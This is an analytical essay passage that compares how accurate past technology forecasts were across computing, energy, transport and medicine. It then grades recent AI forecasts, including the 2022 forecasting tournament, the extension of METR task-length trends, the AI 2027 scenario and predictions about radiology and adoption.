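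The chemical data is weak in a different way, because most of it comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, published just before the oil embargo. Many of these chemicals are made from oil or gas, so their costs were probably steadier up to 1972 than over the next decade. As with the energy forecasts of the 1960s, the year the data ends can make a method look better than it is.

Farmer and Lafond also warn that a unit of a product may change over time. A television in 1970 was much better than one in 1950, but the price series leaves out that improvement. Adjusting for quality would probably raise the measured rate of improvement for many consumer goods. Electricity is easier to compare over time, though rules that make power stations cleaner and safer also raise their costs.

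The dataset's only transport series is American cars, and its only series close to medicine is DNA sequencing. The cost of sequencing fell faster than that of any other technology in the dataset, but it is the price of a laboratory service and is little help in predicting how soon a drug will reach patients.

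## Why some fields are easier to forecast

Computing's lead doesn't appear in every comparison, and accuracy also varies within fields. In Japan's surveys, medical forecasts did about as well as computing forecasts when partly realised topics earned half a mark. The *STAR 21* graders gave computing the same mark as engines. In energy, the US government projects total energy use fairly well, but official projections of solar power were off by a factor of nearly five.

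### Clear performance metrics

Forecasters can plot past values of a performance metric and extend the line, and people checking the forecast can look up the result. If metrics explained why computing forecasts are more accurate, the best forecasts would come from the fields with the longest and most reliable records of measurements.

Within computing, forecasts have tended to be more accurate for quantities with a long record of measurement. *STAR 21* did well on processing speed, which engineers had measured for decades, but missed the World Wide Web, which had no past data to extrapolate in 1992. In *The Year 2000*, as quoted by Muehlhauser, Kahn and Wiener argued that large, aggregate trends suit long-range planning better than events that depend on unique circumstances, though most of their own hundred forecasts were of events.

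Clear metrics do little to explain why some fields are easier to forecast than others. Governments have measured energy use for generations, and railway passengers are easy to count, but forecasts of American energy use in 2000 and of rail traffic were mostly far too high. Cancer trials have precise goals, yet specialists could hardly tell which trials would meet them. A metric lets a forecaster extend a trend, but the forecast will be wrong if the trend does not continue.

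Precise metrics can even lower a field's hit rate, because a forecast with a number in it can miss narrowly, as the solar-cell efficiency forecast did. None of the four items that Albright's panel rated highest contained a number. Metrics may have helped Kahn and Wiener think about computing, but the panel didn't use them to judge those four forecasts.

A metric can also describe the best product on sale but reveal little about the products people use. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two large distributors. For each of 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it compared every product with the best level the industry had reached. For the median specification, only about 1.5% of products came within a quarter of that level. Forecasts of when a given level of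 performance will be available and when it will be typical could therefore be many years apart, even with excellent data.

### Steady cost trends

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright attributes computing's lead in forecast accuracy to a feedback loop. Cheaper computing makes experiments cheaper, so more people can try out ideas. Some of those ideas improve the technology or lead to new uses for it, which keeps the cost falling.

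The hindcasts partly support this. Their errors, measured in years, were smaller for computing hardware than for energy, and production of chips and hard disks doubled about every year, as we would expect if people kept finding new uses for them. But none of the hindcasts counted the people contributing ideas, so the evidence for that step of the loop is indirect.

The trend in 1967 was also less steady than Albright's account suggests, because the yearly doubling of components on a chip later slowed. Yearly doubling from 1967 to 2000 would have multiplied the number of components by more than eight billion, while doubling every two years would have multiplied it by about 93,000. The speed of improvement probably mattered more than its steadiness, because either increase was enough to put computers into most businesses. The forecast therefore came true despite an enormous error in the trend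 behind it.

Individual components improve unevenly even now. M'Hamdi and Jeong counted an advance whenever the best level of a specification rose by more than about 26% from one year of data to the next. Nearly 78% of the runs of such advances lasted only one year. In three-year periods that started with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average, compared with 33% if the gain had been spread evenly.

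Some of this comes from the method, because periods chosen for starting with a jump will show most of their gain at the start even if the jumps come at random. The benchmark also uses the top 1% of products each year, and a year needed only 40 products to count, so one unusual product could create an apparent advance. Still, a forecast of when one specification will reach a certain level could easily be a few years out. Computers as a whole may improve more smoothly because they depend on many components that jump at different times. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances in a larger set of 204 specifications, but adding data on the range of products and the competition between manufacturers gave no better forecasts than the past record alone.

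A harder problem for Albright's account is that other fields also had trends in 1967, and computing's was much easier to call "sustained" in 2002 than it was then. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened, and that only in electronics would they have expected too little. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the American energy forecasts fit it well, since they extended a growth rate that had held for two decades.

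Kay's point also affects the scoring. Albright's judges counted a forecast as correct if it came true by its deadline, which favours fields that move faster than expected. Some of computing's lead could therefore come from progressing faster than forecast.

A good trend doesn't guarantee good forecasts, as the IEA's solar projections show. Albright's account therefore explains which fields people could have forecast, but whether they did depended on their methods.

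Chipmakers also had the advantage of trying to make the forecast come true. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AI, the American semiconductor industry used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps so that companies, investors and governments could plan around the same dates. Moore himself said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they will fall behind if they miss it.

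Setting a target isn't enough by itself, as carbon capture showed by missing the IEA's goal for 2020. Chipmakers that fell behind Moore's law lost customers to their rivals, whereas power companies mostly saved money by not building carbon capture plants.

### Products with many interdependent parts

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of why some products get cheaper slowly, based on how their parts depend on each other. In the model, an inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The new costs are random, and the inventor keeps the change only if they add up to less than the old ones.

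Improvements are much rarer when a technology's parts depend on each other. Suppose that every part costs 0.1 and that a new version is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. If changing a part affects nothing else, one try in ten will improve it. If it also changes the costs of two other parts, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 222 tries. Once every part costs 0.05, the odds fall to one in 20 for the independent part and about one in 1,800 for the group of three.

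In the long run, the total cost after t attempts is proportional to

t^(−1/(γd)),

where d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ is 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% when d is 1, by about 21% when d is 3 and by 11% when d is 6. A fall of about 20% per doubling of production is common in real industries.

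The number of parts in a product doesn't change its long-run rate of improvement. A chip could have billions of transistors and still improve quickly if engineers can change one area without affecting the rest.

When some parts of a product are more interdependent than others, the parts that improve most slowly eventually make up most of its cost. If several parts improve about equally slowly, their improvements average out and the total cost falls steadily. If only one part is that slow, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly when somebody finds a better version of that part. Forecasts would be less accurate for this second kind of product, even if everyone knew its average rate of improvement.

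This could explain why forecasts about vehicles and power plants do badly, but only if the parts of those products depend on each other more than the parts of computers do, which McNerney and colleagues did not measure. They describe a test that would use tables of which parts affect which, such as one engineers have made for the 13 parts of a car's brake system. They did not run the test, and its results would be hard to interpret because a high γ could also make a product improve slowly. The inventors in their model search blindly and never rearrange the design, whereas real engineers often split a product into modules so that they can work on each part separately.

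The model applies to medicine only by analogy, and no one has estimated d for a human disease. A drug acts on a body whose parts affect each other in ways that nobody designed, and companies can't rearrange that body into modules. Ioannidis seems to make a similar point when he complains that laboratory scientists oversimplified disease.

### Small, repeatable products

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt compare how fast 12 low-carbon technologies got cheaper. They sort the technologies by design complexity and by how much each unit needs customising for its site or user. Engineers can't easily simulate a highly complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they refine the design slowly. IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, gives biomass power as an example of a promising technology that has stayed expensive.

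A company that makes identical solar panels can apply what it learns from one batch to the next, while a company that designs each plant for its site has to relearn some of it. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers still need a systematic and replicable way to measure how complex a technology is and how much it has to be customized. Without one, researchers could easily call a technology complex because it stayed expensive, which would make the explanation circular.

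Unit size is easier to measure. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from light bulbs to nuclear reactors and found that smaller, cheaper units tended to spread faster, wear out sooner and get cheaper faster with experience.

Some of these links were much stronger than others. Unit cost explained 80% of the variation in how long technologies lasted, but only 22% of the variation in how long they took to grow from 1% to 50% of their market. Unit size explained 33% of the variation in how much costs fell with each doubling of production. Wilson and colleagues compared only two quantities at a time, and they acknowledge that they left out other influences, such as profitability. They also found that smaller end-use products had fewer parts, but this doesn't test McNerney's model, in which the number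 of parts has no effect on the long-run rate.

Cost overruns are useful evidence about forecasting because an overrun is the error in a forecast of a project's cost. In data on 350 electricity projects, overruns tended to increase with project size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to decrease for solar and wind farms. A large solar farm consists of many copies of a small standard unit, so the builder has already made most of the mistakes on earlier units. For these farms, repetition seems to matter more than project size.

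Cars are an exception, because they are fairly small and cheap but spread slowly, since they needed roads and changed where people lived. Geothermal plants are another. They are large and few, but in the hindcast data they got cheaper with each doubling of production about as quickly as hard disks did. Hard disks got cheaper faster over time because their production grew faster, so small size may help mainly by letting production grow fast.

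Drugs are a clear exception because most of those that enter human trials fail, even though pills are small, cheap and easy to make repeatedly. Repeated production lowers the cost of a known product but has little effect on whether a new compound will work. This may be why forecasts for chips and drugs differ so much, even though factories make both by the billion.

### Rules, testing and long-lived equipment

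Another common explanation is that energy, transport and medicine move slowly because of regulation, infrastructure and equipment that lasts for decades. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured the time from invention to wide use for 13 successful products. They counted from the first laboratory test until the number in use reached 20% of its peak, or of the latest figure if use was still growing. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car.

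The table gives the median times in years. The last row subtracts the 15 years from 1975 to 1990 when a European rule restricted the use of gas to generate electricity, on the assumption that gas turbines would otherwise have spread as quickly as they did after 1990.

| Type of product | Products | Invention to first sale | First sale to wide use | Invention to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer and other end-use products | 9 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
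| Electricity generation | 4 | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Electricity generation without the gas rule | 4 | 24 | 18 | 39.5 |

Electricity technologies took 16 years longer, and the gas rule accounts for only three or four of those. Gross and colleagues suggest long equipment lives as one reason for the rest, but a power station's long life should mainly delay its successor after the successor goes on sale, and the gap at that stage is only three or four years. Most of the delay came before the first sale, which better fits their other suggestion, that companies need time to scale up large units. Solar cells took 37 years to get from the laboratory to their first commercial supply to the German grid, although a version was already powering telephone lines in 1955. Since the cells worked, the delay probably had more to do with their cost.

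These figures come from a small sample of successful products, and the car is the only vehicle. The car's figure of 69 years is partly a result of the definition, because America's population and incomes kept growing and raised the peak. The LED light bulb's figure is 24 years, although LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

Slow technologies also needn't be hard to forecast. Three of the four electricity technologies came within four years of their group's median time, and solar, the slowest, took 12 years longer than the median. Among the nine other products, the car took 42 years longer than the median and the cathode-ray television 17 years longer. Someone who knew these medians would have predicted the electricity technologies at least as well as the other products. Long delays cause errors only when forecasters underestimate them, which Tichy found top experts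 tend to do. Long-lived equipment can improve forecasts, as it does for the EIA's projections of total energy use.

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool argues that energy transitions are not always slow. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises ten cases from his work that affected almost a billion people and took between one and 16 years. France's move to nuclear electricity took roughly a decade. French nuclear power took 39 years in Gross's sample, but that is measured from 1941, long before anyone was building commercial reactors. Gross and colleagues cite a reply to Sovacool that the fast cases mostly replaced an older technology directly, had already spread in other markets, or gave users an obvious benefit. Many computing products have the same advantages, since a new program usually runs on machines and networks that people already have.

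A change in rules can suddenly start or stop the spread of a technology, and forecasters can't predict this from the engineering. After the European restriction ended, gas turbines came into wide use in Britain in only five years. Electric car sales in the United States and China have also diverged because of different rules.

Testing takes a more predictable amount of time, but its result is uncertain. Even without a regulator, somebody would have to run a trial to learn whether a drug works. The COVID-19 vaccines went through large trials and still reached patients in under a year, with governments paying in advance. Much of the usual delay in vaccines seems to come from money and caution, so part of it could change.

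### The choice of forecasts

The gap between fields might also come from which forecasts people happened to make and collect. The collected computing forecasts may be vaguer, cover shorter periods, use trend-based methods more often or predict more modest changes.

Vagueness is probably the weakest of these explanations. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. Vague wording could even have made a forecast more likely to fail under Albright's rules, since ambiguous items split the judges and a few doubtful judges could fail an item.

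Forecast horizon can't explain Albright's result either, because all hundred forecasts had the same deadline. The Army forecasts that Kott and Perconti checked also looked about equally far ahead. In the Japanese surveys, respondents chose the dates, and topics with early dates were much more likely to come true, so horizon may matter more there.

Differences in forecasting method are harder to rule out as an explanation. Mullins treated technology as a single field, so the study can't show whether computing forecasters used numerical trends, the more accurate method, more often than forecasters in other fields.

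The most serious problem is that the forecasts differ in ambition, which may have favoured computing on the 1967 list and sensors and networks in the Army forecasts. Suppose that in every field 90% of forecasts about the spread of a working technology come true, but only 20% of forecasts about something new. Differences in ambition alone would then produce hit rates of 80% for computing and 40% for the other fields if six-sevenths of the computing forecasts were about working technologies, compared with two-sevenths of the others.

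These two rates are invented, and the difference between them is large, though not absurd. If it were smaller, ambition alone could not produce the result. Ambition probably explains a substantial part of computing's lead on the 1967 list, but not all of it. Sorting the hundred items by whether a working example existed in 1967 would help check this.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison between fields should hold fixed the differences that come from which forecasts were collected, such as their horizon, their wording, their judges and how developed the technology already was. It should not adjust for properties of the fields themselves, such as steady trends, interdependent parts and long testing, because that would remove the difference being studied.

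| Study | Horizon | Starting stage of the technology | Wording | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Same deadline | Mixed | Mixed | Same panel for every field |
| Kott and Perconti | Similar | Mixed | Rewritten as flat assertions | Specialists, varying by field |
| NISTEP | Mixed | Mixed | Fairly uniform | Separate panel for each field |
| Fye and colleagues | On record | On record, as maturity | On record, as interpretation needed | Same team |
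| Hindcasts of costs | Same | Already on sale | Exact numbers | None needed |

The hindcasts control for the most factors, but they leave out technologies that never sold and have almost no data on transport or medicine. Among the studies of published forecasts, Fye and colleagues controlled for the most factors, but with only 310 forecasts they could easily have missed a moderate difference between fields.

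None of these studies measures how likely each forecast seemed when it was made. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for other large retrospective studies and found that they had many of the same limitations. He considered scoring more old forecasts himself but decided the results probably wouldn't justify the effort.

The Japanese surveys may offer an easier test, because each topic in the early ones has a stated stage, such as practical use, and an expected date. Researchers could take only the topics on practical use that experts expected within 10 to 15 years, have outsiders judge all the outcomes by the same rule, and compare the fields again. The researchers would still have to rate how advanced each technology was at the time of the survey, preferably without knowing what happened next.

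## How forecasts about AI have fared

If the explanations in the last section are right, forecasts about AI should fall into two groups. Forecasts of test scores should resemble forecasts about computing hardware, because researchers measure the scores often, the scores rise quickly, and a better program needs no new factory or licence. Errors should therefore be large in the score but fairly small in the date, and the forecasts should often be too low. Forecasts about AI in hospitals, on roads and in large organisations should be more like those about medicine and transport, where people usually expected too much too soon. Driverless cars fit this pattern, since the companies building them named dates that were at least five years too early.

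Few forecasts about modern AI that specify a date are more than five years old. Most of the evidence therefore covers forecasts made one to three years ahead, which should be easier than the thirty-year forecasts that Kahn and Wiener attempted.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 169 people questions about AI, climate, biology and nuclear weapons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, and 89 experts. They spent four months trying to persuade each other and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

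By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI systems then achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

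| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred. But all four results depended on large language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have missed all four, much as one mistake by the COVID-19 vaccine forecasters affected every date.

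On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 (40% too low) and the median expert $3.50 (53% too low). Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

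Like the older forecasts, those in the tournament underestimated software and overestimated large plants that need subsidies. But governments and companies had made ambitious promises on both of the tournament's climate measures. Forecasters might have underestimated solar panels, as the IEA did, if the tournament had asked about them.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions and worse on these two climate questions, and in both cases they expected more progress. Their advantage on AI may reflect a better understanding of language models, but general optimism about their own fields would produce the same pattern. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

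The institute's summary gives no comparable errors for biology or nuclear weapons. Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and a forecaster can score well on those by giving each one a low probability. This probably makes forecasts about war and disease look more accurate relative to those about AI.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because some of the quantities changed slowly, and assuming no change would have forecast AI test scores poorly. The result still favours the hindcasting approach, because people with unusually good judgement, months of discussion and a financial incentive did not measurably improve on extending the trend.

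### Panels and surveys since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which answers new questions every few months. In February 2026 the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in which the median expert forecast was 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The median expert still expected too little, despite three years of rapid progress since the tournament.

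Panelists' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected the best system to solve at least 60% of the same problems by 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. So some panelists may be forecasting AI well even though the median isn't, and the institute plans to identify them as questions resolve. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the institute's summary of the forecasts on another question in the same round, about when AI will out-forecast people.

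One of the panel's long-range forecasts may already have come true. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. He reports that Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is one commentator's account and deserves some caution. If it is correct, the forecast wasn't strictly wrong, since "by 2040" includes 2026, but few people who say 60% by 2040 expect the event within a year.

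Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about events too distant to check, so the best evidence of their accuracy is how much the answers change between surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. A change that large in one year suggests that neither date was well founded.

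Forecasts made only a year ahead have done much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median predictions from a public survey with actual AI test scores at the end of 2025. The predictions were about right for RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were fairly close for OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real programs. The median prediction for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, for which the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

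Epoch AI thinks respondents probably misjudged Cybench because they reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending its past scores. Forecasters who ignored the solar trend made the same mistake. Epoch AI also later corrected one of the scores the respondents were forecasting, the OSWorld result, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

The State of AI Report's one-year forecasts have a lower hit rate. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. These figures aren't comparable with the 80% that Albright's panel gave computing forecasts, because the report's forecasts had to come true within twelve months and cover companies and governments as well as models.

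### Extending METR's task lengths

The closest thing AI has to Moore's law is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR also estimates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must be more reliable.

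Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In early 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour, and extending the trend would have given about 3.3 hours a year later. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of nearly four. The trend line would have reached 12 hours after about 25 months, but models got there in 12, so the predicted date was about 13 months too late. This resembles the result for computing hardware. It is a miss under the 30% window, which allows only seven or eight months either way on a 25-month horizon, but it would count as a success if scored by deadline, because models reached 12 hours before the predicted date.

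Forecasters have responded by assuming a faster trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over two years, the horizon grows about 21-fold if it doubles every 5.5 months and 64-fold if it doubles every 4.

To get a date, the forecasters also had to decide how long a horizon an AI needs to be an "automated coder". They define that level as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that brings the date forward by only about six months.

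METR regards task-length measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks, and the strongest models passed that point in the spring of 2026. Later figures are mostly estimates from other tests. For example, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best models, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Checking a task-length forecast against such an estimate means comparing one extrapolation with another.

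There is also a dispute about how well the horizon reflects ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 about tasks their own staff gave to AI. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's measure were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

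A constant 33-fold gap would delay any milestone by about 20 months, since it equals about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the METR trend would give the wrong rate as well as the wrong starting point. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for this, and OpenAI changed its method during the period.

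*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than METR's, and that the gap is not growing rapidly. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, it estimates horizons about 20 times longer than METR's. The author had predicted about four times longer and considers this a clear mistake.

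These estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Naam uses an 80% success rate and Redwood Research a 50% one. But in both, the length of task an AI can do depends enormously on the kind of task. A forecast that AI will handle "month-long projects" by some date could come true for rewriting a program with good automatic checks and fail for most of what an engineer does in a month. Scorers could then disagree about whether the forecast came true, as they could with forecasts of flying cars.

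### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might speed up its own development and reach superintelligence in 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it contains enough numbers to grade. The table shows several results from the group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

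| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date a leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group estimated that, overall, the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew almost as fast as predicted. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%. Averaging by category seems right, although with so few categories a single one can shift the result by several points.

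A pace of 65% can be converted into a hit or a miss. If progress runs at a fraction p of the expected pace, an event due H years after the forecast arrives after H/p years. This is within the 30% window only if p is at least 1/1.3, or 77%. At 65% of the expected pace, every event in the scenario would arrive 54% late and miss, while at 80% they would all hit. A small difference in pace can therefore move the score of *AI 2027* from close to zero to close to 100%, which is a good reason to report the pace as well.

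The accuracy of the task-length forecast depends on which version of it is used. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the forecasters' model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. Both comparisons are fair, since the model implied the first forecast and readers saw the second.

Second Thoughts, a website about AI, objects that the 65% comes mostly from test scores and data centres, whereas the scenario's main argument is about uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work. By the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what it had predicted by then. This objection was strong when it appeared. Much of the shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was at the start of the scenario, which meant the forecast had started too high. The group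 points out in reply that revenue, which it treats as a sign of real usefulness, later overtook the scenario.

By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with Kokotajlo using 75% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the increase came from removing old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. That is defensible if the purpose is to estimate the current pace, but it makes the new estimate hard to compare with the earlier one.

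The predictions about politics and society did worse than those about technology. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring its AI projects together and give them priority for computing power, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. It also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against organised cybercriminals by then, which the group doubts is true of either Anthropic or OpenAI. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in a survey of public concerns. Wise found that much older predictions were also less accurate about politics and society than about technology.

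Other long forecasts have had similar results. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could match human experts by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade away, was about the industry. These grades are one person's judgments, and "on track" is a generous label for predictions that haven't come true.

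### A sudden change in November 2026

For its first eighteen months, *AI 2027* was usually criticized for overestimating AI progress. In November 2026 its authors concluded that they had since underestimated progress on its central prediction.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of test scores 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, didn't cause this. It attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research.

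Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which would put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

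In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, although they had lengthened their timelines during 2025. A forecast date that shifts by a year or more within three months should have very wide error bars, whether it last moved earlier or later.

The November figures remain uncertain. They describe one company, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Even the people who saw that evidence found that some of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much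 of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. If they are right, METR attributes to AI some of the growth caused by spending and other inputs, and the forecasters' August model may have been more accurate than they now think.

### Adoption, jobs and radiologists

A forecast of AI use can be about how much customers spend on it or how many customers use it at all, and the two have behaved very differently.

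Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months.

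The number of users has grown much more slowly. The share of American firms that report using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031. If adoption instead follows the usual S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up until the halfway point, it would reach half in late 2029. Both projections are reasonable, but they differ by more than a year, so eight months of data is too little to predict the date precisely.

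The two measures are consistent if a fairly small group of firms, especially those that write software, is spending heavily. A programmer can start using a coding assistant the same day on a computer the company already owns, while a hospital or bank may first need to change its records, contracts and procedures. This supports the prediction that AI adoption will resemble adoption in transport or medicine only where the work has those obstacles. In software, adoption has looked more like that of computing.

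The best-known forecast that overestimated AI was about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. Ten years later hospitals still employ and train radiologists, and many also use software that flags suspected problems on scans.

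Hinton's forecast combined a claim about what software would be able to do with advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if the whole job disappeared. The claim about software is hard to score, because a program can match specialists at finding one abnormality and be useless for another. The advice was clearly wrong. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, compare it with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result, and a test of image reading measures none of this. Following the advice would have left hospitals short of staff.

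Most forecasts of job losses can't be checked yet. The institute's panel forecast the share of new recruits at 15 large technology companies who have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects it to stay near its present low level in 2026, 2030 and 2040, and some panelists named AI as a reason. The share will be easy to check, but it will be hard to tell how much AI affected it, because companies also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they recruited too many people a few years earlier.

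### Where AI departs from computing

AI tests rarely last more than a few years, whereas engineers have counted components on a chip the same way since the 1960s. METR introduced its present set of tasks in January 2026, and within about four months the best models were too capable for those tasks to measure reliably. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made no predictions for several tests that the AI Futures Project considered among the most important by early 2026, because those tests didn't exist yet. Someone who forecasts a 2035 score on a test from 2026 will probably be forecasting a number that nobody measures by then. This weakens the case for treating AI like computing, because the hindcasts that did well all used long data series in one unit.

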